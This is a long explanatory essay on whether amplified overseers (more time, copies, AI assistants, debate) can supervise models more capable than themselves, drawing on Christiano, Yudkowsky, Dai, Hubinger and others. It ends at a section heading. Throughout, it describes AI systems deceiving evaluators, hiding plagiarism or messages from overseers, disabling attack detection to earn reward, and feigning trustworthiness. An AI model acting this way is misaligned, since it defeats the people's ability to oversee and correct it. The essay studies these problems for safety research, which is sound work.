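# Can Amplification Make Up for an Overseer Who Is No Longer Smarter Than the Model?

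## How training depends on an overseer who can judge the output

Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can reliably supervise an AI system that is more capable than they are. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words. The problem arises because developers train AI models partly by judging their outputs and adjusting the models accordingly. The overseer is the person or system whose judgement decides which outputs earn a reward, or which ones people use. This works tolerably well while the overseer knows more than the model. One family of proposals, called amplification, aims to keep this working beyond that point by making the overseer more capable, through more time to think, many copies working on the same question, or AI assistants. Amplification in this sense does not involve training a new model.

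### Training by reward

A language model that has only learned to predict text can answer the same request in many ways, some useful and some not. Developers use reinforcement learning to shift it towards the useful ones. In each round, the model produces outputs, the overseer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The overseer's score is the only information the algorithm has about whether an output is good.

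OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program looked for the reward function that best explained those choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to maximize that reward. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. This method of learning from a person's choices, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became the standard way to train chatbots.

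Training a model on an overseer's ratings works because judging an attempt is often easier than making one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research agenda, compares the step from demonstrating a task to rating someone else's attempt with the step from P to NP in complexity theory. P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. So the overseer doesn't need to be able to do the task, as long as they can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

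In the same 2017 experiments, researchers tried to train a robot hand to grasp an object. It instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping. The evaluator scored these clips as if they showed real grasps, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper on the same failure, calls performance that looks better than it is "deceptive inflation".

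### A mathematician and a hundred proofs

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove a theorem in ordinary mathematical prose, which no computer can check. The model writes a hundred attempts. She judges each one, and the model gets a reward for those she accepts.

As an invented example, suppose a model weaker than its overseer writes 100 proofs, of which 20 are correct. The overseer can follow every line, so she accepts 19 of the 20 correct proofs and only 2 of the 80 wrong ones. Her false positive rate, the share of bad outputs she accepts, is 2 in 80. Since 19 of the 21 proofs she rewards are correct, training pushes the model towards correct proofs. She also has a superior epistemic vantage point, meaning that she knows at least everything the model knows that bears on whether a proof is good.

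Now suppose a much stronger model gets sixty of its hundred attempts right, using techniques that she would need months to learn. She accepts the proofs that read well, which include thirty of the sixty correct ones and twenty of the forty wrong ones. Sixty per cent of the accepted proofs are correct, the same share she would expect from tossing a coin, so her verdicts no longer carry any information about correctness. They still change the model. She may have favoured familiar notation, a confident tone or a tidy layout, and the model will drift towards more of that. *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that raters who cannot follow an answer may also mark it down when it is correct and original.

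The model in the second case is better at mathematics than the one in the first. The problem is the capability gap, which is how much stronger the model is than the unaided overseer on the task.

Researchers disagree about how readily ordinary training brings this about. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that the account above treats as one: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and the automatic reward that training maximises, which is usually a model of human ratings. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, and gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on the stories in one set-up and by 14.3 on the programs, while correctness hardly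 changed. In the same story set-up, the raters' false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, found that the code cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average to 482 before the model saw them. The reward model did not see the story at all. In most cases the model could not have known the right answer and could earn reward only by sounding right. When they supplied the missing text and used a newer model with room for it, accuracy rose together with reward. Their check covered only one of the three set-ups and involved no human raters. The truncation also cannot be the whole explanation, because when they restored it but kept the newer model and its changed prompt, accuracy was lower, but the original pattern of accuracy falling as reward rose did not return.

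The original team replied that truncation is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The result is useful in a limited way even if that dispute is not settled. The experiment is a weak estimate of how often standard training teaches a model to mislead, but a fair picture of the extreme case, where the source of the reward has no access to what makes an answer correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

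### The bootstrapping idea

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where a training signal could come from. An algorithm can supply the signal for a game of Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for driving. Other tasks, such as designing a transit system, are "beyond human scale" because nobody can look at a design and say with much confidence how good it is, and waiting to see how the system performs takes years.

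Their proposal for such tasks is to let the model help with its own supervision. A person oversees a weak model, then uses that model as an assistant in overseeing a stronger one, and so on upwards. In their notation H is the human expert, X is the current model, and Amplify^H(X) is the composite system of H working with several copies of X. The next model learns from the composite in the way it would otherwise have learned from H alone:

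X_(n+1) = Distill(Amplify^H(X_n))

Distillation is the step in which a model learns to reproduce quickly what the slower amplified system does.

In one round, the mathematician starts with a model that can check a single step of a proof about as well as she can. She is given a sixty-page proof that she doesn't have time to verify alone, so she breaks it into lemmas and gives each one to a separate copy of the model. She asks another copy whether the lemmas together imply the theorem, and one more to look for a mistake she has seen in similar arguments. She reads their reports, asks further questions where two of them conflict, and reaches a verdict. This process, called amplification, is far too slow to repeat for every output in a training run. She therefore collects questions and verdicts from it and trains a new model to give the verdict directly, a step called distillation. In the next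 round, copies of the new model assist her, and she can check a proof that she and the earlier copies could not have.

If all goes well, the final model approximates a vast team of copies of H, although it need not work through the problem the way the team did. The idealised form of such a team, a person who consults copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, is called HCH. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), for this to work the person must be able to break any piece of the task into clear smaller components and do the smallest pieces unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

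Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computational problems. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the shuffle. The helper knows only that this can be done by finding the item's position after half the repetitions, then applying the same half again from there. With about 7,000 calls to this halving rule, the model learned to answer the full question directly. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples across these tasks, though amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question.

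In the experiment, a short program served as H instead of a person. The researchers chose problems that divide easily into parts, and the paper acknowledges that the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. The results do show that the loop can run stably without a supply of correct answers. At each level of difficulty, the amplified system did slightly worse than the model did on the level below, because the amplified system needs several subanswers to be right at once.

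For real tasks, the argument for amplification rests on an analogy with organisations, which often outperform their individual members. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no careers to protect. The team also doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the single model can still learn from the team's output.

Whether the amplified overseer stays ahead of the next model depends on how that model learns from it. A model that only imitates the amplified overseer gets closer to its ability without passing it. The models in the 2018 experiments learned this way. But the paper predicts that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the amplified overseer's judgements and train the model to maximise it, and a model trained for reward can find methods that nobody on the team understands. Within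 a single round, the mathematician and her assistants may then face the same pile of well-written proofs that she faced alone.

### Four advantages an overseer may have

"Amplified" can mean several things, and they help in different ways.

More time can help an overseer judge the output. In the story-reading data that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answers, while the raters in the experiment had three minutes. "Correct" therefore meant what other readers had concluded with more time and more colleagues, and on a task like this, raters can reach the same answers if they have enough time. More time would also help the mathematician if she could have learned the missing techniques in a few months, but not if she would never have understood them.

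With more copies, the overseer can divide the work, as with the lemmas above, or have several copies attempt the same question and compare their results. Dividing the work is possible only when the task can be split into parts. Comparing results catches slips that only some copies make, but not the mathematician's misconceptions, which all her copies share.

Giving an overseer more information can improve its judgment without making it smarter. OpenAI researchers fixed the robot hand's behavior by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, though someone first had to notice the trick. For a language model, the extra information may be its written reasoning or its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several ways of obtaining this information, including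 asking the model follow-up questions, giving the whole transcript to a more capable model, and using "activation oracles", which are models that learn to answer questions about another model from its activations. Later outcomes also provide information. A proof that other people build on for ten years without trouble is probably sound, but waiting that long is impractical for most training runs.

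An overseer can also get help from a rival model, at least as strong as the one under supervision, that is rewarded for finding fault with it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, but a second model only has to point to a flaw in a few lines, which a lawyer can judge quickly. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, develops this idea. The mathematician would only have to recognise the gap on page 41 when the rival showed it to her, rather than find it herself.

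More time and copies of herself give the overseer more of an ability she already has. A rival model or a view into the model's reasoning gives her knowledge she lacks, but she then has to decide how far to trust it.

### The target

Using AI to extend human judgement is called "scalable" or "amplified" oversight, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. Shah and colleagues set the most exact target for it, which is that the human's feedback on a single output should be as good as it could be if the human understood all the reasons the AI system produced that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. They present this as a reduced version of informed oversight, the problem of giving the overseer any information the model has about the quality of its own output.

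Their example is a person rating a move by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays Go better than any human. Staring at the board for longer may not help much. To meet the target, the person would have to give the rating they would give if they understood everything that led the program to the move and could think about it without limit. Go is easier than some tasks because each game has a winner, so the program can be trained without anyone rating individual moves. A contract or a proof in prose has no such clear result. But Go is a hard example in another way. Shah and colleagues concede that some of a system's reasons may be hard to put into words, because they come from statistical patterns in a great deal of data or from concepts without a short description, and a strong Go player's sense of a position may well be of this kind.

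Nobody can consult the ideal judge that the target describes, so a developer can't use the target to measure how close a given overseer has come. The same authors expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap widens. A month to spare, a thousand copies, a full transcript or an adversarial second model would each help an overseer, but none of these is the same as understanding the proof. Which of them can make up for an overseer who is no longer smarter than the model, on which tasks, and across how large a gap?

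## Arguments about what an amplified overseer can know

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 amplification paper, has argued that being smarter than a model is not enough for an overseer to solve the informed oversight problem, because general ability doesn't guarantee that she knows what the model knew when it chose its output. More time and more copies increase her ability but don't give her that knowledge.

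### The informed oversight problem

*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, describes the problem using two agents. A weaker agent, A, produces an output y. A stronger agent, B, looks at y and gives A a reward B(y). B cares about the output's true value, U(y), but cannot observe it directly, so B(y) is only an estimate of U(y).

A has the right incentive if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) from A's point of view. The word has roughly the sense it has in finance, where a share price is efficient relative to a trader who can't predict whether it will rise or fall. B may make mistakes, even large ones, as long as A can't tell in advance which way they will go. One way to write the condition, with E_A for A's expectation, is

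E_A[U(y)] = E_A[B(y)] for every y that A could choose.

The output with the highest expected reward is then also the output with the highest expected value.

Suppose the mathematician from the earlier example marks proofs out of 100 and is typically off by 15 marks (the numbers are invented). If the model can't predict her errors, they average out over a training run, and the model does best by writing the best proof it can. Now suppose she is only ever off by 5 marks, but always in favour of proofs that open with a diagram. Her marks are more accurate, but they give the model a worse incentive, because it can gain marks by adding diagrams. Christiano concludes that a reward function only has to capture the overseer's preferences as far as the agent can tell. The same overseer can therefore be adequate for one model and inadequate for a successor that can predict her errors.

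Plagiarism is Christiano's main example of how this can fail even when B is smarter than A. Suppose a developer wants A to make original art, and A paints a harbour scene by copying the composition of an obscure nineteenth-century painting it absorbed during training and changing the boats. B is a better critic than A, but it has never seen the earlier painting, or saw it once among millions and doesn't recall it, so it judges the harbour scene original and rewards it. Copying a known source is easy for A, but to detect the copying B would have to consider every work that might have been the source, and do so again for each painting in the training run. If A looks pictures up in an external memory while it works, B can read the log. If A stores the picture in its parameters, B needs some way of reading those, which Christiano thinks would take new techniques.

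Arbital gives a version that doesn't involve art. Let O be a one-way function such as SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits and that nobody knows how to reverse. Suppose y is valuable if it equals O(111x) for some x, that is, if it comes from an input beginning with 111. A can pick an x, add the prefix and compute y in a fraction of a second, but B sees only a string that looks random. Finding a suitable input by trial takes on the order of 2^256 attempts, and an overseer a thousand times as fast as B would still need as long as B takes to make about 2^246.

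This version can be solved, since A can give x to B, who can check it in one step. But suppose y is valuable only if it does not come from an input of that kind. If A honestly picks a string at random, no short proof exists that the string didn't come from such an input, while a dishonest A has a short proof that its string did and no reason to reveal it. Cat pictures with hidden messages are a more natural example. If B can't tell which pictures contain messages, B has to give them all the same score. A commenter on the page adds that real decisions have arguments on both sides, so the hard part is getting the negative ones. In the plagiarism case, the negative argument is the title of a painting, which is a few words long and known only to A.

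In "Adequate oversight", Christiano makes a more general point that doesn't depend on cryptography, which is that one agent may find an argument that another never encounters. A lead in general ability may help little here, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose the model puts a day's worth of thought into each proof, which gives it a 1% chance of finding a particular way to make a wrong proof look right. The overseer puts in ten days' worth, so she has about a 10% chance of thinking of the same trick. If the two searches are independent, she still misses the trick about 90% of the times that the model finds it. Reinforcement learning then makes the model use the trick more often, because it strengthens whatever got past her. The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because having the proof in front of her narrows her search, and once she has caught the trick she can look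 for it in every later proof.

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, suggested accepting a low rate of detection and raising the penalty to compensate. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* takes its principle from Jeremy Bentham, who held that a punishment must grow heavier as it becomes less certain. If the overseer catches the trick with probability p, and the model gains g whenever she misses it, then a penalty larger than g(1 − p)/p makes the model lose on average by trying the trick. At a 10% rate of detection, the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain. At one in a million, it has to be about a million times the gain, and a training run may end before the penalty is ever imposed. An innocent proof that she flags by mistake would also get the full penalty. The idea looks usable when detection is unreliable, but much less so when detection is nearly impossible.

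Another suggestion is to reward A for explaining itself. A would choose an action and an explanation together to maximise B's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers B's evaluation of the action. Since A picks both, it can switch to a different action that has a better explanation. The bonus for explaining then influences what A does as well as what it discloses.

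### HCH and epistemic dominance

All this leaves open whether any group of people, however large, could know what a strong model knows. Christiano uses HCH, a tree of people who consult copies of themselves, to pose that question without worrying about the resources required. In *Humans consulting HCH* he imagines a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. The definition refers to itself, and so does the acronym, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

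If each Hugh asks ten questions and the tree stops after six levels of copies, it contains 1,111,111 Hughs. If each works for an hour, the top answer rests on about 127 years of uninterrupted work, though no Hugh has seen more than an hour of it. The full HCH has no bottom level and nobody can build it, so rounds of amplification and distillation can only approximate it.

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, defines in several steps what it would mean for such a tree to know everything a model knows. He starts with what each side believes. This is simple for a question-answering system like HCH, because one can ask it, but most computations don't answer questions in English. His simplest example is a program that outputs 1 when given the number 113327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. It is reasonable to say that the program "knows" 113327 is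 prime, though nothing in it resembles a mind. For a chess program, one might assume that it is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position.

Different methods will ascribe different beliefs to the same computation, so Christiano requires the overseer to compete with the beliefs ascribed by any reasonable method. He admits that he can't define "reasonable" exactly. Intuitively, the method should not itself do the difficult reasoning needed to reach the beliefs it ascribes.

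In the prime-number case, HCH can easily keep up with the program. The square root of 113327 is a little under 337, so if the number were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than 331. The top Hugh can assign each of the 67 primes up to 331 to a different copy of himself to test by division. When all the copies report a remainder, he knows that 113327 is prime.

The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. Requiring the overseer to be more accurate about every single quantity would be hopeless, because even learning a true fact pushes some of a person's other estimates the wrong way. Christiano instead takes the standpoint of a third party, say an engineer who has to decide whether to rely on the overseer. Write 𝔼 for the engineer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the model. The overseer dominates the model, from the engineer's standpoint,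 if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The condition means that the engineer still expects the overseer's estimate to be right on average, whatever she learns about the overseer's and the model's estimates. Suppose she learns that HCH gives a proof a 30% chance of being valid while the model's behaviour implies 90%. If HCH dominates the model, her own estimate should be 30%, because HCH's estimate already accounts for any evidence behind the 90%. If she moves up to 50%, she thinks the model's behaviour reflects information that HCH has missed, and the condition fails.

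Christiano says that an overseer epistemically dominates a computation when the overseer's stated beliefs dominate every reasonable set of beliefs ascribed to the computation. No fixed overseer can do this for all computations, since a more sophisticated computation always exists. So he considers a family of overseers that grows with the computations it oversees, and calls the family ascription universal if each member dominates the computation it oversees. He hopes the overhead is modest, for example that a version of HCH with a budget of kn steps, for some constant k, could dominate a similar version with a budget of n steps.

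Awkwardly, the definition depends on who is judging, as Christiano himself points out. A debate that he arbitrates might qualify from his own standpoint, but one that Alice arbitrates could not, unless he believed that Alice knows everything he knows. Dominance also describes what the engineer expects and doesn't guarantee what will happen. A model can still get lucky with an assumption that any sensible overseer would have called silly. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because the reason to worry about a model is the expectation that it will find something the overseer can't, and dominance removes the grounds for that expectation.

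If HCH dominates the model it oversees, the scores it gives during training are efficient estimates relative to the model, as informed oversight requires. Suppose the model prefers y₁ to y₂ because it expects y₁ to score higher. Any reason the model had to think y₁ worse than it looks would already have lowered y₁'s score. The successive overseers in iterated amplification are meant to approach HCH, so if HCH can't do some useful kind of reasoning even with unlimited copies, more rounds of amplification won't add it. This is why Christiano thinks the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal.

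He doesn't think any of the candidates he lists, including HCH with tools for reading a network's internals, is plausibly universal without further mechanisms. He worries about cases that involve searching over many programs for one that predicts well. Suppose the search finds a program that reasons from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can handle this case if it sees the training data, because it can check that the axioms would have predicted the data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the same deductions.

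A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder, because HCH has to find out which clumps of atoms are Alice and Bob before it can learn anything about them. An even harder case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large matrix according to a mathematical rule and reading off one entry. The program's track record shows that this entry is informative, but the other entries may also encode true beliefs about the world, and nobody has said what they mean. Christiano hopes that searching for an interpretation isn't much harder than the search that produced the program, though he calls his discussion speculative.

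In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Alex Zhu illustrated the worry with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 mathematical results, many of them through flashes of insight he could not explain. Asked how he had solved a puzzle about house numbers, Ramanujan said that as soon as he heard it he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then the fraction came to him. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of his claims, so step-by-step reasoning is enough to check them, but no mathematician since has reasoned in his style. Zhu saw no grounds for thinking that a tree of people who spell out their reasoning could reproduce the intuitions of a theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did.

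Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has questioned Christiano's proposals at length, guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover and then reason the same way. He thought this was possible but saw no reason to expect it to be efficient. Understanding a convoluted algorithm might first require a new theory of why it works, and the computation required could grow much faster than the constant factor Christiano hopes for.

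Christiano answers that an overseer may use an intuition simply because it works. If Ramanujan's claims keep passing the checks, "his claims are true" is a simpler hypothesis than "his claims are true only when someone can check them", and HCH may rely on it. HCH also doesn't have to rebuild everything. Fitting a straight line to data is much easier than designing the line by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that the person who fitted it lacks. The hard case is a theorem-prover with aims of its own, which gives true answers to win trust that it will exploit later. Its answers alone don't reveal this, so an overseer must know what is going on inside the prover to dominate it.

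This reply seems to me to shrink Zhu's objection without removing it.

An overseer can rely on a black box for the kinds of claims she has tested it on, but informed oversight also requires her to know what its answers are based on.

### What speed and copies add

Ramanujan's case suggests that minds can differ in ways other than how long they think. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, much as people are better at it than other animals.

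In these terms, more time gives an overseer speed and more copies make her a collective, but neither directly gives her quality. Bostrom argues that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Their direct reach differs, and he expects a quality superintelligence to solve some problems that the other two, for practical purposes, could not solve directly.

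His claim about indirect reach is of little use to an overseer, though it sounds encouraging for amplification. Suppose the mathematician, even with a thousand years and a million copies of herself, can't follow the model's proof but can build a better mind that can. She would then depend on two systems whose work she can't judge. She needs direct reach, meaning that she and her copies understand the proof themselves.

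Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed this point against Christiano in 2018. As he understood the proposal, each simulated person would work for at most a day, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. He imagined an agent that starts the day knowing only arithmetic and is bright enough to grasp algebra by the evening, when its run ends. He asked how any number of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives. He chose this technique because no everyday metaphor conveys it well enough to use in a design. He argued that at least one agent would have to understand calculus, and none runs long enough to learn it.

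The agents could still produce the technique by passing slips of paper according to rules, as the parts of a computer do. Yudkowsky objects that their good intentions would then have no effect on the result. He borrowed John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room as a whole gives sensible replies. The man can't get the room to order the dish he wants. Likewise, a million decent people who each handle one step of a design can't tell whether it serves a good or bad purpose, because none of them understands it.

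Christiano replied that dangerous behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation. His plan is to start with agents that don't do any of these, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He said this was different from arguing that a whole must be decent because its parts are. He accepted that a team of well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful optimisation without knowing it, and that amplification fails if ability can't grow without such optimisation. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether cognitive work can be divided, and proposed settling this by experiment on simple tasks where their intuitions differ. The 2018 experiments couldn't settle it because the researchers had chosen problems that divide easily.

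Yudkowsky also argued from a comparison with AlphaGo. During training, AlphaGo's search improves on the moves its network would suggest by itself, and the network then learns from the search, much as distillation learns from amplification. This works because each game ends with a winner, which gives the system an external measure of success. By contrast, a network might suggest slightly better moves the longer it runs, up to some limit, and a second network could be trained to jump straight to the moves the first would end on. Nothing in that training would take the second network past the limit, because its only standard is the first network's final opinion. Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that would be enough because people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

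That concession sets an upper limit on what amplification can offer. Amplification can in principle reach the right verdict if a person with unlimited time would reach it and the work divides into pieces of a day or less. Yudkowsky's example bears mainly on the second condition, since he said himself that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty. A mathematician who could learn the model's techniques in six months meets the first condition but may fail the second, because it is far from obvious how to divide six months of learning among people who each start from nothing and work for one day. They can leave notes for one another, but each reader still has only a day to understand them.

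### Turning down what the overseer does not understand

An overseer who can't follow a proof might reject it. In an exchange with Christiano about informed oversight, Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't also give a low score to any proposed action whose reason they can't see. The model would then take only actions the overseer understands, and later rounds of amplification would expand what the overseer can understand.

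Christiano's main objection concerns competitiveness, meaning whether a safely trained model can keep up with one trained without such care. Suppose an action works well in practice, but it is very hard to discover why. He thinks much intelligent human behaviour depends on regularities of this kind. An overseer who rejects whatever she can't explain will reject the action. By the time her successors can explain it, newer models will have found more sophisticated actions that work for reasons the successors can't explain. The rule therefore keeps the model permanently behind, and people who want results will use a different one.

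Dai asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action after observing that it works. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the model may know why an action that looked good wasn't. He gave the example of an AI system that defends a computer network and is rewarded by the owner whenever there seems to have been no attack. The system can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. Seeing every bit that crosses the network hardly helps the owner, since harmful traffic can look innocuous to someone who doesn't understand it.

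He also doubted that the rule has a clear meaning. Any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that she doesn't, so actions can't be sorted by whether she understands their consequences. The mathematician may understand each line of a proof and still miss that a definition on page 3 has changed by page 40.

Dai then proposed a less demanding test, in which the overseer asks how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve of actions with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but so does anyone who makes decisions. Christiano thought the two situations differ because someone who reasons her way to a sophisticated plan generally knows why it works. A powerful search instead selects plans that look good to her, which favours plans whose faults she won't notice. He added that this is also true of her own plans if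 she finds them by a powerful enough search.

Dai wondered whether the overseer's real handicap was memory. The model has learned from all its training data, while she starts each case without those lessons, so perhaps she should have access to the data too. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to think the problem might be solvable. But access to the data doesn't ensure that she will learn everything from it that the model did.

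Dai's rule works, but the overseer has to reject some good proofs because she can't follow them. If nobody needs the model to exceed her understanding, that is the only loss, and the rule is a sensible precaution. Christiano's objection is strong to the extent that developers are competing, or that the task is one people can't do in ways they understand.

### A model that outgrows its training target

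In Christiano's scheme, a new model learns from the answers of an amplified team, and that team or a stronger one also oversees its training. This is meant to keep the overseer ahead of the model. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has compared many such proposals, pointed out that this makes the overseer at least as strong as the training target, which is the team's answers, but not necessarily as strong as the trained model. The model is whatever network the training process finds, and it may be weaker or stronger than the target.

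Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect an imitator to be more capable than what it imitates. Building a program that plays Go exactly like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku, so that a scholar couldn't tell the difference, is harder than building one that beats him. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A faithful imitator needs the abilities of the system it copies, plus whatever it uses to do the copying. A model that matches the amplified team on every answer might therefore have abilities that comparing its answers with the team's would not reveal.

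For safety, Hubinger relies on checking that the model is myopic, not on the overseer being stronger than the model. A myopic model aims only at the answer in front of it and never at making later oversight fail. An overseer would have to look inside the model to establish this. Hubinger also suggests checking the model repeatedly as it develops, with an amplified copy of an earlier version inspecting the current one. If the model fails an inspection, the developers can search back for the last version that passes and retrain from there. Halving the range each time, they would need about ten inspections to search a thousand saved versions.

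This assumes that training changes a model gradually. Dai questioned that assumption because people sometimes see where a line of thought is heading and jump to the end, and some future training method might do the same. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods weren't smooth.

Dai also raised a threat that can arise without the model intending to deceive anyone. Training favours whatever scores well, so if a harmless-looking line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, training will strengthen that line of thought. An overseer who checks the model's reasoning for signs of hostility will find none. Hubinger expected the worst attacks to come from the model, because the training process is much less intelligent than the model it produces. Dai replied that a less intelligent process with far more computing power may still find every flaw eventually.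 The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera supports Dai's worry, because it fooled its evaluator without planning to.

### How far an overseer can be stretched

Amplification is meant to bring the overseer closer to what the model knows, but there is also a case for keeping it small. People trust an overseer because they have some experience of how she behaves. They know roughly what happens when a careful mathematician takes a month over a proof instead of a day, or asks five colleagues for help. If she was honest and sensible before, she very probably still is. Bostrom observes that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Nobody has experience of what a person is like after thinking for that long, or knows whether she or anyone else would have endorsed at the start the judgements she ends up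 with.

Using many copies that each work for a day avoids that danger, since no copy has time to change much, but the group as a whole can still change. Christiano expects ideas to compete and spread in a large enough group, and the ones that survive may amount to beliefs that no member ever examined. Yudkowsky expects that if the group contains a process that searches for whatever wins its members' approval, the process will find ways to manipulate them, because people with a day to think are easy to manipulate.

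Christiano thinks that giving a person arbitrarily complex inputs is likely to lead to bad behaviour. He therefore imagines restricting each person in the tree to a small enough range of messages that they can respond reasonably to all of them, and says that the team as a whole may still need further protection. The usual names for the two arrangements, high-bandwidth oversight (the person sees a great deal at once) and low-bandwidth oversight (the person sees very little), come from *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

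*Towards formalizing universality* notes that a person restricted to short messages knows less than the same person unrestricted, because some of what people know comes out only when they can look at something large. The mathematician might recognise a flawed strategy from the overall structure of a sixty-page proof without being able to say which line revealed the flaw. Restricting the overseer to protect her therefore makes it harder for her to dominate the model. Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive. According to Dai, Christiano was evenly split between the two arrangements.

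Iterated amplification is meant to add up many modest steps into a large gain in capability. If each round doubled what the overseer could do, twenty rounds would multiply it by about a million, and no one would ever have to trust a system more than twice as capable as the last one they had reason to trust. The argument is an induction, so every step has to hold. If each round independently had a 98% chance of leaving the overseer as trustworthy as before, the chance of getting through all twenty would be about two in three. Real rounds wouldn't be independent, because the same person, with the same blind spots, takes part in each.

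## Proofs that a weak judge can check a strong model, and their conditions

An overseer who doesn't know what the model knows may still be able to check its work if the model does most of the labour and leaves her only a part she can manage. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has exact results on when a weak judge can do this with a far stronger party that may be lying. Each result holds only under certain conditions, which determine whether the mathematician can use it.

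### Checking and producing

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave as head of alignment at OpenAI, Leike (2023) argued that evaluating is easier than generating in many fields. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can choose between smartphones they could never build. A reviewer who would miss a bug in a large code base can usually confirm it once a second model points to the line and gives an input that triggers the bug. Leike believes the same holds for research, including AI alignment research, so he wants AI systems to produce that research and people to judge it with AI help.

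Leike granted some exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and writing one's own signature is much easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine. (Someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the key can make it.) Leike cares about whether the exceptions include the tasks people want AI systems to do.

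The alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that checking is easier than producing as a general rule. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he traces that intuition to the complexity class NP. Checking probably is easier within NP, but NP leaves out every problem whose solutions are hard to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one in a line, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

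This refutes the general rule but leaves Leike's question open. The checker in Wentworth's example has to handle any program, while an overseer can insist on programs that obviously stop. She will then reject good outputs whose merits she can't see, which is the drawback Christiano described in his exchange with Dai.

Leike's example of consumer products is also less reassuring than it looks. A customer can compare two phones' cameras in a shop but can't tell which phone sends her messages to a third party. Wentworth makes the same point with single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow air out of the room and so draw in warm air from outside. This wastes much of the cooling, but buyers still like them because the air in front of them is cold.

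### Tasks with a short certificate

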